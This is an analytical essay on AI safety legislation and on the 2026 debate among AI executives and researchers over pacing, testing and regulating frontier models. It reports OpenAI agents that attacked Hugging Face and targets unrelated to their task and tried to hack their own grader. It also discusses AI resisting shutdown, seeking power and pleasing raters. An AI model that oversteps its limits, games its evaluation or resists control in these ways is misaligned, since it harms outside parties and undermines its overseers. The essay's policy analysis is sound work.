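OpenAI's position shifted further. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. Two months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that requiring government approval to release powerful models would be disastrous. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that listed safety first among its priorities and included a section on the security and accountability of frontier models.

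On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. It was concerned that AI could speed up its own development, and the call came after some of the company's own agents had gone rogue (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). It wanted testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The duties would depend on what a model can do. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, added that the company would work for a shared international approach to when developers should slow down or halt, even if that meant its models improved less rapidly (ABC News, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

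Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) was partly right to call OpenAI's change of position a U-turn. The company had gone from supporting voluntary testing to supporting mandatory testing, and from rejecting a government check before release to requesting a form of one. It had already preferred national rules in 2024. Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI also continued to work on state bills, an approach its top strategist calls "reverse federalism", even as its president helped fund a super PAC that wants to override state laws. The company has since backed one concrete proposal, the third-party safety reviews in the FRONTIER Act, a congressional bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

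### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

A few days after OpenAI's announcement, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that turned the discussion from testing to the speed of AI development. In 2023 thousands of people had signed an open letter asking for a pause in the largest AI training runs. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense then, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Researchers could have learned little from them about alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that current models do show the relevant failures, and he believes that even one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

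Two developments changed Amodei's mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building the next ones. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei fears that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, a large group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The damage was small. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was forecasting capabilities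 that nobody had yet observed, but he noted that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of others.
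2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Under pacing in this sense, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

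The second step raises an antitrust problem, because an agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly looks much like illegal collusion. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks without requiring officials to attend. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the European Union could not easily do the same, because it abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". A law that set the pace for every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not need an agreement among themselves.

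### How other executives replied

Altman agreed within a day that the industry needed "to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Musk posted that "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the idea. Altman wrote that progress would remain rapid but be slower than it could be, because monitoring models and preparing safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) are a significant burden. He thought the burden was well worth it and said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

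Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. ABC News describes his vision of AI's future as more optimistic than his rivals' and reports that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, replied that the companies were already free to slow down. No law obliges a developer to train its next model, and an executive who believes the model would be dangerous can wait. This is a fair challenge to anyone who warns of catastrophe and keeps building. But if one company waits while its competitors carry on, it loses customers and influence, and the danger arrives at nearly the same time. For this reason, Amodei had divided his plan into one step that Anthropic could take by itself and two that it could not.

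Well before the essay, in June 2025, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He accused Amodei of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei denied having said. Huang argued that developers make a technology safe by working in the open, where others can examine it. Open publication helps outsiders find faults, but it does less to prevent misuse because it also gives the model to people who would exploit those faults.

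### A proposed law and a six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei answered Sacks's challenge in practice, while still calling for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Companies would have to assess risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or organizations they license would test the models. The government could block a release, and even training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

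Amodei suggests that the speed limit be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. He wants to prevent each model from building the next without people understanding what is happening. He does not want to ban AI from helping with routine engineering, which it already does at every leading developer.

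This is very different from Anthropic's position in 2024, when it asked Wiener to replace enforcement before harm with liability afterwards. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei now rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety. He wants regulation as well as liability, and would not let companies escape lawsuits by showing that they complied with the rules. He also writes that a federal law should mostly be a floor, with states "free to go further in most areas". Only a month earlier, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had discussed a leaked Anthropic draft bill that would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than passing nothing.

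Amodei also announced several measures that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law:

- The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its parameters from theft.
- It will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.
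- It will move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work, as Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reported.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures can keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

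Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he was ready to extend it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the same paragraph, in which Amodei also puts the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months.

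The delay may be a large commercial sacrifice, but its effect on when dangerous AI arrives looks small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled this effect, and Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of its length. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

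Waiting periods do better in the same model. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. The estimates for the legal wait generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

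Anthropic also wanted more than a delay. If its engineers use the six weeks to make a model harder to steal, the benefit does not depend on when someone else reaches the same capability. Lifland's deeper disagreement is about how long a slowdown must last. The forecasters believe that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he thinks developers can build it safely.

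### How far companies can restrain themselves

Amodei bases his case for self-restraint on what he calls a "Race to the Top". A careful company can publish its safety methods for others to copy and use its good practices to attract recruits. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. His reason for staying at the frontier is that a leading company has more of this influence, though he concedes that staying there also speeds up the field.

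Some evidence supports the theory. Altman matched the promise on evaluators within a day. On the day of the second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI had also delayed its next flagship model, and that moving past each capability threshold should require proof of sufficient safeguards. Companies can act like this in weeks, while a legislature may take years. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic lost business by holding its Mythos model back for four months and by turning away firms under Chinese control.

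It is harder to show that competitors would copy a practice if it meant losing their position, or keep to it when money runs short. In *The Nation* in 2024, Lovely noted that all the major AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments but that compliance had been imperfect. Mowshowitz objects that a leader who races in order to set a good example draws others into both races, which is a poor trade if the example is inadequate.

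*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, by the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), makes the most detailed case against relying on the companies. It addresses Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf writes that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. An evaluator invited by a company can stay only as long as the company likes.

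Karpf also sees a difficulty with evaluators' pay. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn similar salaries, the money probably comes from people with a large stake in the company. If they earn a fifth as much for the same work, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also cites a critic who considers METR, the evaluation group Amodei named as an example, too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it.

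Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei believes the industry should regulate itself. Even in his first essay, Amodei asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and in the second he proposed giving officials the power to stop a training run. But Karpf's practical objections remain. Until a law requires them, evaluators can work inside Anthropic only with the company's consent. A law can stop companies from removing evaluators, but it still has to settle who pays them and whether they may go to work for the companies they inspect.

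### Companies that still resist

Among the large developers, Meta's position on safety rules is the furthest from those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown, and in 2025 Meta declined to sign the European Union's code of practice. In 2024 it complained to Wiener that SB 1047 would make developers responsible for open models they no longer controlled, under standards that did not yet exist. That objection is stronger against a liability rule like this one than against a requirement that Meta test its own models before release. Meta's favorable comments on SB 53 suggest that it can accept disclosure rules.

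Google's position is less clear. It opposed SB 1047 unless amended, yet Hassabis supports slowing the industry down, although that does not commit the company to any particular bill. Andreessen Horowitz accepts a disclosure standard but has not accepted a duty to test models or act on the results. OpenAI no longer opposes binding rules, but it still wants Congress to set them.

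## Researchers against the safety bills: LeCun, Ng and Li

Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li all opposed SB 1047, but for different reasons, so a rebuttal to one often doesn't address the others. LeCun thinks fears of AI escaping human control are fantasy. Ng objects to regulating a general-purpose technology instead of the products people make with it. Li wanted AI laws but thought the bill would damage open-source software and university research.

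### LeCun on the limits of language models

LeCun argues that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, don't understand the physical world and will not lead to human-level AI. In his view, a more intelligent system would have no urge to dominate people unless its designers gave it one, and engineers can make such systems safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. He therefore considers rules on research premature, and says they would leave AI in the hands of a few companies that keep their models secret.

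In posts and interviews in early 2024, LeCun supported the claim about language models with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at roughly 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerves, has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes. The largest language models had trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, roughly one-fiftieth as much. The raw count exaggerates the difference, because much of what a child sees hardly changes from moment to moment. LeCun responds that this repetition is what allows a child to learn how objects behave.

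LeCun has also argued that language models are unreliable because they write one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of sending the answer irretrievably wrong. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1 percent, the chance is 37 percent after 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. This assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one, but today's models often notice and correct their mistakes. A mathematical proof needs a long chain of correct steps, and LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI can prove theorems, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026).

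LeCun's current argument is easier to defend. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports his view that language models do well at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while the physical world is much less predictable. No robot can do the tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training, and no car can drive itself everywhere, though teenagers learn to drive in hours.

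LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which develops "world models", systems that predict how their actions will change their surroundings. The company trains them to predict an abstract summary of what will happen, without every visual detail. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun considers language models a dead end. TIME's *Yann LeCun* reports that other researchers mocked his earlier ideas about neural networks for decades before those ideas succeeded.

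But even if he is right again, the conclusion about safety bills doesn't follow. The harms listed in SB 1047 include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and help with biological weapons, and neither requires human-level AI. A model that writes software well could attack a power company's computers without being able to load a dishwasher. LeCun's argument is a reason to doubt predictions of imminent superintelligence, which matters for bills that would slow AI research, but it has little bearing on a duty to test for dangerous abilities that language models may already have.

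### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in the *Scientific American* article "Don't Fear the Terminator" that people confuse intelligence with a desire for dominance. Humans compete for power because they evolved as social animals, and a machine has no such history. LeCun said much the same in 2023, when Fortune (2023) presented him as the dissenter from Sam Altman's and Elon Musk's warnings of disaster. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) writes that he still isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

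Stuart Russell answered LeCun in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019. He argued that a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no interest in power, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. He said almost any goal would give a machine the same reason. LeCun replied that no sensible engineer would build a powerful machine with one open-ended goal and no safeguards, and that designers would correct mistakes as they found them.

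Russell's example shows that a machine could resist control without an evolved instinct for dominance, but not how often real systems will do so. LeCun's reply makes designers responsible for choosing the right safeguards. His proposal for doing that is more specific than most of the public argument over AI risk.

LeCun also objects to the warnings themselves. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls extinction fears "extremely destructive" and says some high school students are depressed because they take these fears seriously. That is a good reason to speak carefully about uncertain risks, but it doesn't help determine how large the risks are or what developers should be required to do.

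### Objective-driven AI

LeCun set out his alternative to language models in a 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", and later named it "objective-driven AI". Such a system plans its actions under constraints that its designers build in:

1. It estimates the present state of the world from its sensors or other data.
2. It considers possible sequences of actions, and its world model predicts the state that each action would produce.
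3. A task objective scores how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. Guardrail objectives add a penalty for any predicted state that is dangerous or forbidden.
4. It searches for the sequence with the lowest total score, takes the first action or two, observes the result and plans again.

In simplified form, the system chooses actions a that minimize C(sₙ) + G(s₁) + … + G(sₙ), where C is the task objective and G is the guardrail penalty. The world model f predicts each state s from the previous state and action: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).

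Developers train a language model on examples of acceptable behavior and hope that it generalizes to new requests. An unusual prompt can still bring out behavior they tried to remove, which is known as a jailbreak. An objective-driven system would instead apply its safety rules to every plan by checking the predicted consequences, whatever the user had asked for. In Seoul, LeCun said that any system that acts needs the ability "to predict the consequences of its own actions", because otherwise nobody can be sure it will act safely.

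LeCun gave examples of guardrails in a LinkedIn post in August 2025. Designers would hardwire a system to pursue only the objectives people gave it, within limits that included submission to humans and empathy. They would also add many simpler rules, such as not running people over. He compared these built-in objectives to animal instincts.

For example, a robot might be able to carry a tray across a room by a shortcut with a task cost of 1 or a detour with a cost of 2. Its designers set a penalty of 100 for hitting someone. If the world model predicts a 10 percent chance of a collision on the shortcut, the shortcut's total cost is 1 + 10 = 11, and the robot takes the detour. If the model wrongly predicts a 0.5 percent chance, the total is only 1.5, and the robot takes the shortcut. The guardrail works as designed in both cases, but how well it protects people depends on the accuracy of the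 prediction.

Defining the penalties is harder still. A collision is fairly easy to describe, but designers would also have to turn "empathy" or "submission to humans" into something a computer can measure, and a system that searches many plans may find one that scores well while violating its designers' intent. Russell's coffee argument is also more worrying for a machine that plans toward explicit goals than for one that imitates human writing, so LeCun's guardrails would have to penalize every important way of avoiding control.

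Guardrails raise a further difficulty for someone who wants developers to publish their models. An attacker with enough skill to edit a downloaded objective-driven system could delete the guardrail term, so the safeguards would constrain the system only in the hands of ordinary users.

LeCun described the task as difficult but solvable through engineering, 金融界 reports. The site notes that world models have yet to show reliable planning in complex real settings. He also said that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain a language model completely. According to a Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said at the same event that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. The two remarks are consistent if fine-tuning makes dangerous answers rarer without eliminating them.

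The companies that the safety bills cover sell language models. LeCun's confidence about the future depends on objective-driven AI, a design those companies haven't adopted. A legislator could accept everything he says about it and still want developers to test the models they have now.

### Jet engines and rogue agents

In May 2024, after a senior safety researcher resigned from OpenAI, LeCun wrote on X that it was far too early to worry about controlling AI, because nobody had even a hint of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat. He compared the worry to someone in 1925 demanding to know how to control aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across an ocean at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that engineers could not have made jet airliners safe before anyone had invented the turbojet, and that they later did so through decades of refinement.

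He said in Seoul that developing AI under proper safety standards was safer than building jets. He added that AI advances gradually in many areas, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule humanity.

The comparison with jets is of limited help to opponents of regulation, because the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design of an aircraft engine separately from the aircraft that uses it. Airlines and manufacturers also face accident investigations and mandatory repairs. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* similarly points out that regulation has made food, medicines and buildings safer, and that their developers often have to test them before release.

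LeCun could fairly answer that no government certified jet engines in 1925, and that early rules might have prevented engineers from experimenting. SB 1047 would have regulated development, because some of its duties began before training, but it would not have required anyone to get permission for an experiment. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) stresses that the bill had no licensing system. The argument that regulation is premature is therefore stronger against a law that lets officials stop a training run than against SB 1047, and weakest against a law that mainly requires companies to publish their safety practices.

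In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and called the incidents "totally preventable". He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that are supposed to keep a program away from other systems. In Seoul, he similarly attributed recent AI-related attacks on South Korean financial firms to a lack of security expertise at the companies using the agents.

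He is probably right that better sandboxes would have stopped much of this, but his account of the agents is more doubtful. *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of Ng's newsletter The Batch, reports that the agents understood that breaking in was off limits and did it anyway.

LeCun's account of the incident counts against the belief that nobody can control AI, but it still supports some regulation. When a company could have prevented damage to outsiders and didn't, courts normally ask whether it took reasonable care. If, as he says, AI developers don't understand security well enough to contain their own agents, there is a case for making them meet a minimum standard.

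### Open models and control by a few companies

LeCun's fear of concentrated power did not depend on his views about AI's other dangers. In an October 2023 post on X, he told Max Tegmark, a physicist who had called for a pause in AI development, that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were helping people who wanted to ban open AI research. If they succeeded, he warned, "a small number of companies will control AI", which he regarded as the real catastrophe.

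LeCun defends open models partly for political reasons. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, so whoever controls the assistants will influence what people know and believe. Open models would let other countries and groups build assistants that reflect their own languages and values. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a largely automated campaign, he told a US senator on X that the company was scaring people so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence".

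LeCun is also working on a practical alternative. According to Nam, he is chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, which is trying to build a large model through federated learning. This method lets separate organizations train a shared model on their own data without sending the data to a central server, so countries and companies could pool what they know while keeping control of their records.

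The strength of the concern about concentration depends on how a bill affects published models. SB 1047 might have discouraged companies from publishing their best models, while SB 53 mostly required disclosure, which an open developer can manage as easily as a closed one. LeCun has a stronger case against the federal proposals of December 2026, which would let the government block dangerous models. Regulators might approve closed models and refuse comparable open ones, because a closed company can promise to monitor its users or withdraw a model if something goes wrong, while a developer cannot take back published parameters.

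Blocking publication could be the right decision for a particular model. If a model would help someone make a biological weapon, publishing it is dangerous because its developer cannot recall it. But LeCun has identified a real drawback, which a law could limit by blocking publication only of models with demonstrated dangerous abilities and by letting outside researchers study those models under supervision.

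### Ng's electric motor

Ng's main argument rests on a distinction between a technology, a tool with many possible uses, and an application, a product that meets a particular need. It doesn't depend on whether LeCun is right about intelligence. In December 2023 Ng told a US Senate forum that legislators can decide what they want from an application and regulate accordingly. For example, they can require medical devices to be safe, software that assesses insurance or loans not to discriminate, and self-driving cars not to cause accidents. They have much less basis for deciding what to require of an all-purpose technology.

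In an article for TIME, Ng compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than its motor, because the dangers of a blender are different from those of a bomb. A motor's manufacturer also can't guarantee that no customer will build a bomb with it. Ng thought AI developers would be in the same impossible position if the law made them liable for what others did with their models.

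For most uses of AI this seems right. A model that summarizes documents poses different problems in a hospital than in a marketing department. The hospital knows its patients and procedures, while the model's developer may not know that the hospital is a customer. Rules for medical software can require evidence about diagnosis that it would make no sense to require for a general model.

The comparison works less well for the harms in SB 1047. A motor adds little to the destructive power of a guided bomb, and the bomb maker can easily buy a different one. If a model supplied the missing steps for a biological weapon, it would be more like the explosive than the motor, and governments regulate who may make and store explosives. The final bill also required developers only to take reasonable care, which is far less than the guarantee Ng described.

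AI agents are another problem for his distinction. Unlike a motor, which does nothing until someone puts it into a machine, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, before the models were in any product. The Batch attributes the episode to poor testing and training, and argues for better software engineering and safety practices instead of a pause. It reports that OpenAI's monitors would have flagged the intrusion more than a day in advance, but that the company had not used them on those tests. These were the developer's failures, and a law about medical devices, loans or blenders would not have covered them.

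Ng's position is therefore a stronger argument against a law that makes developers responsible for everything their customers do than against one that requires them to secure their own testing. As a general principle, it would rule out both laws. It is the broadest objection to safety bills, since even a duty to publish a testing plan regulates the technology rather than its applications. It is also the objection that fails most clearly once a model can do harm without having an application.

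He also argued that SB 1047 would especially hurt open-source developers. In *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance*, an issue of his newsletter, he wrote that many teams have no revenue to pay the lobbyists, auditors and lawyers they would need to comply with unclear requirements. Most such teams were far too small for the bill to cover.

But some noncommercial developers may have been an exception. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Goldman that public bodies, charities and groups of researchers also train large models. The bill valued computation at average cloud prices, so a group with free time on a public supercomputer could have crossed the cost threshold without having $100 million. An exemption for noncommercial research, or public money for compliance, would have dealt with this.

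### Ng on fears of extinction

Ng agrees with LeCun that AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ng told the Senate forum the odds were about one in 10 million over a century. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry had encouraged them in order to get publicity and influence regulation. He had said in 2023 that large companies used fear to create rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them.

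If Ng's estimate is right, the expected number of deaths from AI-caused extinction over the next century is about 800, out of a world population of roughly 8 billion. That would not justify a very expensive law. If the probability were 1 percent, the expected number would be 80 million, so the argument depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate precisely. SB 1047 also covered much smaller harms, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage, and Ng's figure doesn't measure how likely those are.

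The evidence for Ng's suspicion of the warnings is mixed. Big companies can gain from rules that small competitors can't afford, and Altman did ask Congress for regulation in 2023. But the latest wave of public alarm began when a researcher left Anthropic and published a post accusing his former employers of gambling with people's lives, which is hard to explain as marketing for the company. Constantin found that other people had imitated the post, and she saw no sign of an organized campaign. She also points out that the European Union's AI Act lists both the practical dangers Ng wants to prioritize and the loss of control he dismisses, so lawmakers don't have to choose between them.

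Ng supports some regulation. He told Goldman that he would "love to see" rules against nonconsensual deepfake pornography, and he welcomed government funding for work on harmful applications. He and Wiener disagreed mostly about whether the law should regulate AI models or their uses.

### Li on open source and universities

Li, by contrast, began from the view that AI needs governance. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, published in *Fortune* on 6 August 2024, Li (2024) called legislation "critical" to the safe development of AI and offered to help Wiener write a better bill. She objected to the methods of SB 1047 and to what it left out. She later helped lead the expert group whose report shaped California's next attempt.

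She argued that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused a model, although no developer can predict every use. She was especially worried about "budding coders and entrepreneurs". Most of them would not have counted as developers under the bill, because they did not train or fine-tune models at the scale it covered. The August amendments required the large companies that did to take reasonable care, and a court would have considered what a developer could reasonably have foreseen.

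In her best-known claim, about the shutdown duty, Li wrote that every model above the threshold would need a "kill switch" and that people would be reluctant to build on a program that someone might delete. Garrison Lovely calls this claim false (Lovely, in *With Newsom's veto, Big Tech beats democracy*). He is right about the final text, but the bill's wording was less clear when Li wrote, and she had some reason to worry.

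Experts disagreed about how much the amendments helped. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that open-source developers cannot track every change to their code or make sure that an off switch still works. He thought compliance would remain a significant burden even after the amendments. An analyst warned in GZERO Media's *California wants to prevent an AI “catastrophe”* that the bill seemed to assume developers had some control over models others derived from theirs. The final wording resolves the off-switch problem but not the wider question of developers' responsibility for modified versions.

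Li's concern about universities followed from this. Academic researchers have far less data and computing power than the big companies, so they often study models that companies publish. If the bill led companies to stop publishing them, students would lose access to the systems they need to understand. This is a good point regardless of the exact wording of the shutdown duty. But her conclusion that the bill would be "a death knell" for academic AI was too strong, because it would hold only if companies withheld nearly everything useful, including models below the thresholds.

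She also feared that the bill would cover universities directly if governments gave them enough money to train large models. To be covered, a university would have to use more than $100 million of computation on one model, which Li acknowledged was far beyond academic budgets in 2024. A dangerous model would be just as dangerous if a university trained it, and a university that could run a project of that size could probably afford to test the result.

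Li wanted a "moonshot" program of public investment in AI education and research. SB 1047's plan for CalCompute was a modest step in that direction, though her article doesn't mention it. The plan didn't guarantee funding, but it weakens the impression that the bill would only burden universities.

Li found it most alarming that the bill did nothing about bias and deepfakes. Wiener answered in Goldman's article that other California bills dealt with those problems, and said, "You can't do everything in one bill." That answer seems sufficient, because a law can address one kind of harm and leave another to a separate law, unless passing the first makes the second less likely.

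Yoshua Bengio published the opposite view in Fortune (2024) nine days after Li. He called the bill "a positive and reasonable step" toward both safety and long-term innovation, and expected it to encourage research on AI safety. He and Li wanted many of the same things, but she expected companies to become defensive and share less, while he expected them to put more effort into making their models safe. A company might have reacted in both ways at once.

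### Academics against the bill

Like Li, researchers at the University of California and the California Institute of Technology opposed SB 1047, and they wrote open letters against it. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* also reported that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist who directs a laboratory at Berkeley, shared Li's concerns about the bill. A separate online petition, *Open Letter*, urged Newsom to veto a bill "fraught with unintended consequences" and asked for AI safety laws of a higher standard.

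Academics were divided over the bill. Russell, who also teaches at Berkeley, signed the letter for it with Bengio, Hinton and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, and other academics signed the open letter supporting it. Researchers who need published models had a particular reason to examine the open-source provisions closely, but their expertise in building AI gave them no special knowledge of how Meta or any other company would respond to a new law.

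The objection about research access is also stronger against some bills than others. A duty to report incidents or protect whistleblowers does not reduce a university laboratory's access to models. Disclosure may even help researchers by showing them how companies test models that outsiders cannot study. Liability for modified copies could reduce access, and a law that lets officials block a release could do so more directly. A bill could limit the damage by guaranteeing qualified researchers access to models that the public may not download, although they would then depend on whoever granted the access.

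## Researchers for the safety bills: Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell believe that nobody yet knows how to control an AI system more capable than people, and that governments should not leave AI companies to work it out alone. They supported SB 1047 as a first step and have since asked for much more.

### Why Hinton changed his mind

For 49 of the 50 years he worked on neural networks, Hinton believed that brains were better, he says in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*. His new view of digital intelligence was one of his reasons for leaving Google in May 2023, according to Brown in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

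Hinton was impressed by how much a language model could store. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he put the technology behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion. Yet GPT-4 held "hundreds of times more" knowledge than any one person, so he suggested that it might have a better way of learning than the brain does, Fortune (2023) reported. The comparison is weak evidence at most, because GPT-4 had also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of that text, which suggests that the brain learns more efficiently.

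His argument about copying is stronger. A developer can run identical copies of a model on thousands of computers and give each one different data. Each computer calculates how the model's parameters should change, and the computers combine their results so that every copy learns from all the data. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring. One person can't load another's connections and has to learn from words.

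Bengio, who credits Hinton for this argument, writes that language carries only a few bits of information per second, while computers can exchange trillions of parameters. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each come to 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At five bits per second, a person would need about 100,000 years to pass them on.

This explains how AI systems could come to know more than any person. To explain why they would be dangerous, Hinton relies on an argument about goals.

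### Control as a step toward other goals

In May 2023 Hinton described to the BBC a "nightmare scenario" in which chatbots begin to seek power, according to Fortune (2023). An agent that can plan will break a large goal into smaller ones. Money, access to computers and freedom from interruption help with almost any large goal, so an agent may pursue them whatever its user asked for. Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot rests on the same reasoning. Neither argument depends on machines having the instinct for dominance that LeCun says they lack, but both depend on the agent planning far enough ahead to see that these things would help, and on it not having learned in training to hold back.

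Hinton returned to the subject at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) quotes him as saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. He compared human supervision of a more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult, and said that there are few examples in nature of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. He also criticized reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training models to give answers that people rate highly. A model trained this way can learn to please its raters without acquiring the goals its developers intended.

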